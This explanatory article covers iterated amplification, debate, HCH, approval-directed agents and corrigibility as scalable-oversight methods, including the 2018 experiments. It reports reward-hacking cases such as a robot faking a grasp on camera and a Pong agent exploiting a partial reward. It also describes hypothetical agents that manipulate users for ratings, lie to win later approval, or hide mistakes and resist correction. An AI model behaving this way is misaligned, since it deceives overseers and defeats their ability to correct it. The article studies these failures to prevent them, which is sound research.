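# Iterated amplification, debate and the human judge: aligning AI by breaking hard judgements into easier ones

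## What problem are amplification and debate meant to solve?

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well by themselves. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In both methods, a person still decides which answers are good, but AI systems help that person decide. Research on supervising AI systems on such tasks is called scalable oversight.

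### Learning from human choices

A machine-learning model needs a training signal, meaning the labels, scores or comparisons that teach it what counts as a good answer. For some tasks a short program can supply this signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Most useful tasks have no such program, and writing one by hand is awkward even for tasks that look simple. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than one trained only on a person's choices between video clips.

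Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the clip-comparing method, which runs in a loop:

1. The agent (the AI system in training) acts in its environment, at first at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
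3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will pick.
4. The agent practises by trial and error to get the highest score it can from the reward model. Its behaviour changes, and that gives the person new clips to compare.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

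$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's choices. The researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious.

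The reward model is meant to save human time, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody can watch all of it. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which required less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 hours in simulation. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are hard to understand. Developers later applied the same method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

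Two failures from this early work matter for what came later. The first occurred in a variant where the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Researchers can deal with this by collecting new comparisons throughout training.

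The other failure came from the limits of what human evaluators could see. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared on video to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, but the fix depended on someone noticing that the gripper was empty.

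### Tasks beyond human scale

A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a gripper to pick up a block, and a model can learn these by copying. For other tasks, a person can only judge the result. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it flip, but anyone can see whether it landed on its feet. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this to a distinction in computer science between problems whose answers are easy to compute and problems whose answers are easy to check. They also consider tasks where a person can't tell whether the result is right even with an explanation, because the behaviour may be too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to spot.

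*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced amplification to machine-learning researchers, calls such tasks "beyond human scale". One person can't perform them or take in enough information to judge how well an AI performed them. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

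Their most detailed example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A good comparison needs forecasts of how many people will ride and where the bottlenecks will be, along with estimates of delays, building and maintenance costs, and disruption during construction. It also needs value judgements, such as how to weigh money spent now against money spent in twenty years, or a faster trip for one group against a less reliable one for another.

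Developers could train an AI for this task to imitate the verdicts of human judges, but those verdicts may be far from the best available. They could instead train it on data about how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

### When an easy measure replaces the real goal

For a task like that, developers tend to pick something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. The problem is Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it the target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors, gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ordinarily, a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach. If developers reward it for using bleach, it may simply pour the bleach down the drain.

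The amplification paper gives an example with higher stakes. Suppose the real goal is long-term benefit to society. Nobody can score that directly, but users' reports of how satisfied they are might be a decent guide. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent trained hard to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Reported satisfaction was correlated with benefit for the behaviour people had seen when they chose the measure. But training explores well beyond that behaviour and favours whatever scores highest, including ways of earning high ratings without providing the benefit.

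The satisfaction case is hypothetical, but the empty gripper is a small real example. The evaluator approved a grasp that hadn't happened, and training reinforced the behaviour that won approval. This also shows that human approval is itself a proxy. A reward model predicts what a person will say, so if the person is consistently wrong about something, an accurate reward model will reward the error. It is hard for a backflip to look right without being right, but much easier for a transit plan.

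*Concrete Problems* used the term "scalable oversight" for a milder form of this difficulty. The owner of the office-cleaning robot cares about how happy they would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can inspect every training example for that long, so training has to rely on quick checks, such as whether the owner seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass both checks by hiding the mess under the rug.

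But the owner in that story could judge the work correctly, given enough time. A reward model is a sensible response to a shortage of time, because a network can learn from a few careful evaluations to predict the rest. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem by a harder case, in which the AI may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. More time may not enable those supervisors to judge the work correctly, and a reward model won't solve the problem either, because it can only learn from judgements that somebody was able to make. Amplification and debate are attempts to solve this harder case.

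### Small judgements, large questions

Both methods have a person judge only small pieces of a large question and have machines connect those pieces to the whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with network security. No one can look over a large network and tell whether it is safe, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and can keep splitting until a piece is small enough to judge, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In amplification, AI assistants answer the subquestions and the next AI trains on the combined result. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers until the point in dispute is small enough for a person to settle. Both methods require that the task can be split into pieces a person can recognise and judge, and that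 the machines can be trusted to put those pieces together.

Amplification and debate are meant to produce capable AI systems whose behaviour is aligned with human intent. Speaking on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aims rather than its skill. An assistant who buys apples for someone who would have preferred oranges has made a mistake, but was still trying to do what that person wanted. A highly skilled system that flatters its users to get good ratings isn't aligned in this sense, even if the users are pleased.

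"Want" also has to mean more than a first reaction. The owner of the office wants a clean office, not just one that makes a pleasant impression at the door. The definition is imprecise in places, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, or what someone with confused or conflicting wishes wants. It is also narrower than asking an AI to do what is right, because an AI could faithfully try to help a person whose aims are bad.

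### From blog posts to 2026

Christiano worked out much of this in blog posts in the mid-2010s. A post from January 2016 describes HCH, an imagined ideal in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. *Concrete Problems* followed in June 2016, the experiments with video clips in June 2017, and the debate paper in May 2018. The amplification paper came out in October 2018, the same month that Christiano (2018) began collecting older and newer posts into a single sequence, *Iterated Amplification*.

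Neither 2018 paper tested its method with human judges on a hard question. The debate paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. The amplification paper used toy algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-coded program in place of the person. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

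The problem is pressing in 2026 because models now do work that takes skilled people a day or more, and checking all of it properly could use up much of the time the models save. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people also struggle to supervise an AI agent that works outside their expertise.

Simply giving the reviewer an AI assistant has had mixed results. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on their test tasks than either the model alone or the same people unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch the model's errors, using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. On questions that the model got wrong, panels of three unaided raters reached the right answer 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6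 per cent for panels who saw the model's top three candidate answers. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop, but it is a bad sign for oversight, whose purpose is to catch the model's errors.

Amplification and debate offer more structure than a chat window or a list of suggestions, but whether that structure is enough remains unsettled. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists both as candidates for supervising AI on hard research tasks but says it is unclear whether they work there. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

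## How does iterated amplification work, step by step?

In iterated amplification, a human expert, H, answers questions with help from several copies of the current version of X, the model in training. Christiano and colleagues write this team as Amplify^H(X). The team is slower than X alone, since one answer takes several calls to the model, but its answers should be better. X learns from these answers.

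In the 2018 paper, a human, H, works as a team with copies of the model being trained, X. H reads a question, thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help, gives it to a copy of X and reads the reply. After a few rounds, H answers the original question. X then learns to produce the team's answer on its own, which is the distillation step. A better X gives H better help, so the team's answers improve and X can learn from them again.

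### Four processes at once

H would be far too slow to supply every training example. The paper therefore adds a second network, H′, which learns to imitate H. Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. The system draws a question Q from a pool, and H answers it with help from X. H asks a subquestion Q₁, receives X's answer A₁, and carries on for a fixed number of rounds before giving a final answer A. The system saves a transcript of the exchange: Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂ and so on, ending with A.
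2. H′ trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict which subquestion H will ask next and what final answer H will give.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ answers them with help from X, just as H did. This time the system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs of questions and answers.

H takes part only in the first process. The researchers expected H′ to need much less data than a network learning the whole task, because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine the replies. But H′ has to keep learning throughout training. X's replies are nonsense at the start and mostly right later, so H reacts to them differently. An H′ trained only on early transcripts would not have learned how to use a good reply.

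### Thirteen steps through a permutation

A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and never sends two items to the same one. If σ is the rule, σ(x) is the item it sends x to, σ²(x) is the result of applying it twice, and so on. In one of the paper's tasks, X receives a permutation and has to work out where an item ends up after a given number of applications, up to 63.

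X reads the whole permutation, but H can only look up one value of σ at a time. The researchers set it up this way because the material behind a real question may be too long for a person to take in, such as a hundred-page design document. H therefore has to split the question without seeing everything it is about, and uses this rule:

$$\sigma^{2n}(x) = \sigma^{n}(\sigma^{n}(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2n+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{n}(\sigma^{n}(x)))$$

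To go an even number of steps, H asks X to go half the distance, then asks it to go the other half from there. For an odd number, H also looks up one more step.

Take a permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 back to 1. (The numbers 3, 6 and 8 trade places among themselves and play no part here.) Thirteen is twice six plus one, so to find σ¹³(1) H asks for σ⁶(1), then asks for σ⁶ of the reply, then looks up one step. Six is twice three, and three steps are few enough to look up. Written out in full, the question splits like this:

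- σ¹³(1) = 2
  - σ⁶(1) = 4
    - σ³(1) = 2, from the look-ups 1 → 4 → 7 → 2
    - σ³(2) = 4, from the look-ups 2 → 5 → 1 → 4
  - σ⁶(4) = 7
    - σ³(4) = 5, from the look-ups 4 → 7 → 2 → 5
    - σ³(5) = 7, from the look-ups 5 → 1 → 4 → 7
  - σ(7) = 2, from one look-up

The full tree takes thirteen look-ups, as many as following the permutation one step at a time, so splitting the question saves no work by itself. The saving comes from distillation. Once X can answer questions about σ⁶ directly, H can find σ¹³(1) with two calls to X and one look-up, without building the full tree. In each round of training, the team splits a question only once.

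This also explains the order in which X learns. At first X answers at random, so if H asks it for σ⁶(1), the reply is a random number and H's answer for σ¹³(1) is useless too. But H can find σ² and σ³ by look-ups alone, so the team answers those questions correctly from the beginning, and X learns to copy the answers. Once X knows σ² and σ³, the team can handle powers from 4 to 7. Once X has learned those, the team can handle 8 to 15, which includes the σ¹³ of the example, and two more rounds of doubling take it to 63.

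The team that X imitates gets better whenever X does, so X's training target keeps changing. In the paper's measurements for this task, X was always a little less accurate than the team. The team was slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below, because it needs several correct replies to get one answer right. To keep training stable, the researchers ran the assistants on an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

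### When combining the answers takes judgement

In the permutation task, H puts the replies together by a fixed rule. The choice between two transit designs needs more from H. Christiano and colleagues sketch a decomposition that looks roughly like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of riders does each serve well or badly, and what matters most to those riders?
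    - How many people will use it, and can the busiest routes carry them?
    - How fast is it, and how often will it break down?
  - Which costs less?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - What will it do to the landscape and to daily life in the city, during construction and afterwards?
    - How should costs today weigh against costs later?
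  - What could go wrong with each design?

Many of these are questions of fact, and an assistant could answer them by finding figures and extrapolating trends. Others mix fact and value. To weigh present costs against later ones, H needs to know the interest rate on the city's debt, what the money could earn elsewhere, and how much the residents care about having things sooner. At the top of the tree, H has to decide how much extra cost a gain in usefulness justifies and which risks are acceptable, and can't settle either question by looking up facts.

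X should learn these values along with the facts, without a separate step, because H's way of weighing the replies shapes the team's verdicts and X learns from those verdicts. The researchers contrast this with writing down a reward first and then training a capable agent to maximise it. They point out that without an outside measure of how good a transit system is, a person's decomposition defines the task. If there were such a measure, nobody would need the decomposition, because an AI could simply search for whatever predicted the measure best.

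That makes H's choice of questions very important. If H never thinks to ask about riders who can't climb stairs, that consideration is missing from the team's answers and from everything X learns from them. An assistant might raise it when H asks what could go wrong, but the training process doesn't guarantee that. In the paper's plan, H would also hand over more of the work as X improves, including combining the answers and even choosing the subquestions. Many of the value judgements would then come from what X had learned of H's earlier ones.

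### What the experiments tested

In the paper's experiments, a hand-coded program stood in for H on five puzzles. Ordinary programs can solve all five, so the researchers could always check X's answers. For comparison, they also trained the network by supervised learning, which here means giving it the correct answer to every question.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
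| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after n steps? | Go half the distance, twice, with one extra step if n is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions? | Find the two variables in x's definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
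| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Each task started at size 8, for example a permutation of eight items, and grew to size 64. The size went up whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the team's answers. The supervised network also needed to start with small problems, even though it was trained on the right answers.

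X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised network. OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it.

Amplification required far less work from the expert than supervised learning did. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, each about how to split a question or combine replies. X still trained on a vast number of examples, but H′ and the assistants produced them without H. If H were a person, collecting 24,000 decisions would be expensive but possible, whereas collecting tens of millions of answers would not be feasible.

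This roughly doubled the method's computation per question. To produce one training example, the system had to call H′ and X between three and ten times each. It then used each example about ten times before discarding it, so producing the examples took about as much computation as training on them.

These results show that the loop can be stable and that X can progress from easy questions to hard ones without being given the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave out most of what would make a real task difficult. Most importantly, no human took part, so the researchers say the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or on whether a network could learn to imitate them doing it. OpenAI said that using a person would have introduced complications, and that it planned to do so later.

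The look-ups also made the task easier. When the program playing H looked up a single value of σ, it always got the correct one, so every chain of reasoning started from correct facts. By contrast, a person deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious will sometimes be wrong.

The pool of questions was also simplified. It has to contain the questions people care about and every subquestion H might ask along the way, because X only becomes useful on questions like those it has practised. This was easy for the puzzles because the subquestions were smaller versions of the same problem. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that the researchers trained a new model for each puzzle. A model that helped with transit planning would have to answer questions about bond markets, construction and commuters'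 habits, and someone would have to work out in advance what to put in the pool.

Finally, X learned by copying the team's answers. For many important uses, Christiano and colleagues expected the team to supply a reward instead, and X would practise to earn more of it, as the backflipping robot did. According to Evans and colleagues, the 2018 paper was the only one that had implemented the method by mid-2019.

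### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had already described this loop, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They used it to train a program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their "expert" is a tree search, which examines possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. Their "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without searching. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the search finds good moves in those positions, and a new apprentice learns to predict those moves. The search then uses the new apprentice to decide which continuations to examine, so it finds better moves next time.

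Both halves of the loop worked well in Hex. A network trained on the moves of a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead, so imitation lost almost none of the search's playing strength. A search with a trained network inside it beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games, whereas a plain search run for twice as long won only 56 per cent.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017, Christiano drew the parallel with a program that DeepMind had just built on the same principle. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that its training tries to make small:

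$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here **p** is the network's first estimate of how likely each move is to be the right one, and **π** is the estimate after a search. The middle term pulls **p** towards **π**, just as X learns to match the slower team. In the first term, v is the network's prediction of how the game will end, and z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The last term only keeps the network's weights (θ) from growing too large.

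Amplification has a counterpart to the middle term of AlphaGo Zero's loss function, which trains the network to match the results of its search, but none to the first, which trains it to predict the winner. A game of Go has a winner even when both sides play at random, so a network that develops bad habits will lose games, and those losses will correct its predictions. If X and its assistants develop bad habits when they compare transit designs, there is no final score to reveal them. In the discussion under the post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said that this was part of the reason for running the experiments.

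Christiano deliberately gave up the outside objective because a faithful reward is so hard to write, and AlphaGo Zero suggested a way to do without one. Its network learns from an improvement procedure, the tree search. If researchers could find a procedure that made a model more capable while keeping its aims the same, they could replace the search with it and run the same loop. One candidate is a person who splits a question into smaller ones and weighs the answers to them.

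The name "iterated distillation and amplification" now covers looser versions of the idea, including one in which nobody plays the part of H. In that version, used by Deep Cogito, the company behind *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), a language model uses extra computation to reach a better answer and then learns to give that answer more directly.

### Why a little help can be enough

The method assumes that a person working with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the team's answers are still worth learning from, and the next team starts from a better X. DeepMind (2017) similarly described AlphaGo Zero as improving a little in each round, which led to ever stronger versions.

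The researchers compare the team of copies to a human organisation. Using ten copies to do a job 10 per cent better can be worthwhile in training, though nobody would hire ten people for that gain, because the extra copies are needed only until X learns to give the improved answer alone. The copies can also work one after another, as they must in the permutation task, where the second question about σ⁶ depends on the answer to the first. The researchers expect no office politics among the copies, since training rewards each one only for solving the problem it is given.

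The shortest-path puzzle shows how a little help works. H wants the first step on the route from x to y, and asks X for it. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and discards any that isn't a neighbour of x. If both remain, H asks X how far each is from y and takes the closer one. This method finds routes poorly when X is weak, but as long as X's distance estimates are better than chance, choosing between two suggestions will tend to beat taking a single one, and X can learn from that improvement.

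It isn't quite enough for the team to help at all. Anthony and colleagues note that learning speed depends on how far the expert outperforms the apprentice and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. If the team scores one point higher than X on some test, but X loses two points in learning to imitate the team, X hasn't improved. The team also has to keep helping at every level. If people can usefully split a question about bus routes but not one about what makes a city pleasant to live in, X will stop improving on the second kind of question however long training runs.

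In Hex, researchers can detect such a stall by playing the new version against the old one, but they have no equivalent test for questions that no person can judge.

### What the finished model learns

H splits questions into pieces only to produce training examples. X is trained on questions and final answers, and nothing in that training requires it to follow H's steps. In the permutation example, H asks for σ⁶ twice because H can see only one link at a time. X receives the whole permutation, so it could learn to detect that 1 lies on a loop of five numbers. Thirteen steps are two full trips around the loop plus three more, so the answer is σ³(1). The researchers measured only how often X was right, so it is unknown whether their networks learned anything like this.

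Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the whole problem. A model that always had to work through H's tree would be slow, and would probably lose out to models trained in other ways. If all goes well, X approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say (the ideal known as HCH) while answering as quickly as any other model of its size.

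One quick answer can replace only a limited amount of work. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single-digit multiplications and multiplications by ten remain. But a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers would generally be harder. They add that no model can compress every exponentially large tree of questions into a single call. Similarly, AlphaZero's network plays chess very well but not perfectly.

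When X's quick answer isn't good enough, developers can keep using the team after training, just as AlphaZero still searches during matches. This takes more work for each answer, but it leaves a record of subquestions and replies that a person can read. X leaves no such record when it answers alone, even if H would have approved the steps behind every example it learned from.

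## Why would the trained system still want what the human wants?

The training loop doesn't measure what X is trying to do. X learns to give the team's answers, and after enough rounds those answers concern questions that H could not judge alone. Christiano still expected X to stay aligned. His reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If a property holds at the start and each step preserves it, then it holds after any number of steps.

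### The argument, premise by premise

Call the starting model X₀, the model after one round X₁, and so on. The argument needs four premises:

1. The starting system is aligned. H is a person with decent aims, and X₀ imitates H well enough to be a useful assistant.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. If Xₙ is trying to do what H wants, so is the team Amplify^H(Xₙ).
3. Distillation preserves alignment. If the team is trying to do what H wants, so is Xₙ₊₁, which learns from the team.
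4. Each round adds capability, and the gains don't run out before X is good at the tasks that matter.

If all four hold, X₁ is aligned because X₀ was, X₂ because X₁ was, and the model after a thousand rounds is aligned and far more capable than H. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* criticises the method and identifies the last three as its key assumptions.

This plan is attractive because nobody ever has to align a very powerful system from scratch. Christiano stressed that the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training always stays small. X's overseer is the human H working with several copies of a recent version of X, so it should be slightly more capable than the system it oversees.

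The first premise looks like the easiest. In the 2018 experiments, X₀ was a network that answered at random, so it had no worrying aims. Suppose H consults two copies of X in each round, and X learns perfectly. After one round, X imitates one person working alone, since the random assistants were no help. After two rounds, it imitates a person with two such assistants, three people in all. After n rounds, it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds. Everyone in the group is H, so every member is trustworthy if H is. The other premises are needed to extend this result to real groups and real learning.

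### HCH, the ideal at the end of the process

If the rounds continue without limit and X always learns perfectly, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, the post from January 2016, defines it with a question-answering machine. H can put questions to the machine, and it replies exactly as H would reply if H had the same machine. As an equation, for any question q,

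$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q,\ \mathrm{HCH})$$

where the right-hand side is H's answer to q when H can consult HCH. Someone trying to prove a theorem, for instance, might see that it would follow from three smaller results and ask the machine for each. A copy of H takes up each one and may split it again, until some copy receives a statement it can prove directly. The proofs then travel back up to the person who asked.

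Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". It gives alignment a target without requiring anyone to write down a list of values. It also splits the safety question into two, and the approach fails if the answer to either is no. The first is whether HCH's answers would reflect what H would want on reflection. The second is whether training would produce anything like HCH.

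The definition of the ideal doesn't always determine a single answer. If H passes a question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, every possible answer satisfies the equation. In the discussion under the post, a reader described a worse solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that H alone doesn't determine HCH unless every chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions rather than trust the method to avoid them. H can make the chains end by asking only smaller questions, as the program did in the permutation puzzle.

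The same reader asked what a limited version could do with ten levels of people, each of whom had one day and ten questions. That adds up to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this version could start with no calculus and get to general relativity, at least if people could send each other pointers to longer material. The reader doubted it, because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

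Christiano also distinguished HCH from what a real learning algorithm would produce. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Errors can enter at every level, and HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P. Christiano suspected that HCHᴾ would be less capable than P, and said it was unclear whether it would continue to reflect H's judgement. If H is guarded and refuses to act on advice that is hard to follow, the system is safer but less capable. In 2016, it was an open question whether a prudent person could have both safety and capability.

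### Acting on what the overseer approves of now

A team can also train X by rating its actions instead of supplying answers to copy. Christiano described a version of this in 2014 and called it an "approval-directed agent". The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead chooses actions for their expected consequences. If its designers get the goal slightly wrong, it has a reason to work against them and hide the mistake. An approval-directed agent whose overseer is tired and rates carelessly will probably just do careless work.

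The timing of H's approval matters. Suppose X could win H's lasting admiration with a clever lie. H would reject this plan if X described it now, but would rate it highly after being deceived. An agent that maximises the ratings it will eventually receive therefore has a reason to lie that it would not have if it followed H's present judgement of the plan.

H's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, X thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that H knows whether it will. If H always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so X crosses. If H instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999 and a fatal crossing 0, the detour has an expected rating of about 0.999 and crossing still has 0.99, so X takes the detour.

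Relying on approval seriously limits X, which can only do things that look good to both X and H. H will give a poor rating to a chess move that is brilliant for reasons H can't see. And if X searches through enough possible actions, it will find some that H approves of only because their descriptions are misleading. Christiano proposed solving both problems with amplification, where the overseer is H together with copies of X, which can explain the chess move and spot misleading descriptions.

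### Corrigibility

H most needs to approve of being able to fix X. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, helps them clarify their preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Others often use the word more narrowly, for behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the name to Robert Miles.

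Christiano thought corrigibility would be easier to preserve than a full set of values. Suppose X has learned H's values but gives a little too much weight to economic growth. If X just pursues those values, it will build successors with the same fault and have a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct the fault. A corrigible X with the same fault knows that H would rather have it gone, so it helps H look for it. Systems that start out slightly different can therefore end up in the same place, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction". He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because small stumbles don't take them off course.

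Corrigibility also requires less knowledge of H. To trade shorter journeys against higher fares for a city's residents, an AI has to know their preferences in detail. It can know much less about them and still predict that they don't want it to lie to them, or that somebody who presses the off button wants it to turn off. These predictions should also get better as X becomes more capable.

This changes what the induction has to preserve. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. Alignment comes in degrees, and a small loss in every round could add up to a large one. Christiano's 2017 post concedes that some of his earlier arguments should have been about corrigibility instead. If X stays in the basin, it will help correct gradual drift, so the only dangerous failure is one large enough to knock it out.

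But the basin helps only a system that is already inside it, and training may not put X there. H can reward behaviour that looks corrigible, but nobody can reliably tell the motive behind an action. An X that accepts correction only because this currently serves its goals would look the same. Christiano considered that kind of corrigibility fragile, since a slight difference in values would be enough to make X and H adversaries. He also granted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of the learning itself, for example on unfamiliar inputs.

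Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it was simple enough to write down and check. He worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a principle it would think about and reinterpret. He gave roughly even odds of finding a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems.

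### Would a tree of people share one person's judgement?

In 2018 Yudkowsky raised a series of objections to amplification, and Christiano replied to each. The first challenged the second premise. Yudkowsky had earlier asked what the team would look like without distillation, and Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, though none of them understands the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that the replies seem fluent. The person has no control over what the replies ask for, even if they order a meal.

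Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. A tree of people who begin the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening, might somehow produce a design that uses this method. Nobody in the tree would understand the method, so nobody could tell whether the design was for a good purpose or a bad one. Each person's decency extends only to what they understand, so it doesn't make the design good, just as the decency of people operating the parts of a computer doesn't make its program good.

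Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said the argument had never depended on such a guarantee. In his view, systems become misaligned because of particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure. The plan was to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat. In the transit example, asking an assistant to estimate the cost of a route adds little of this pressure, while asking for the wording most likely to make the city council love the route adds a lot.

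Yudkowsky worried that a large enough tree would end up searching, without anyone intending it, for outputs that make the people inside it report approval. People with a day to think are not hard to manipulate. Christiano accepted that such a search would leave the alignment problem unsolved, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without one. He thought they really disagreed about whether hard thinking can be split into pieces, and hoped to settle that with experiments on simple tasks.

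Even a harmless-looking way of splitting a question can go wrong. Suppose H receives the question "What does the user want me to do?" and divides it into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" Both questions seem reasonable, and two honest assistants could answer them. But the resulting action is optimised for an approximate model of the user, and nobody asks the user or leaves room for correction at any step. The procedure therefore isn't corrigible, even though the people carrying it out are.

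Lack of context causes a problem that is harder to notice. One assistant finds that a transit design saves money by running fewer evening buses in one district, another finds that it closes a station there, and a third finds that it raises fares on the longest routes. Each reports a small drawback. H, who reads only the three summaries, might not see that one neighbourhood is losing its connection to the city, though someone who read the whole plan might.

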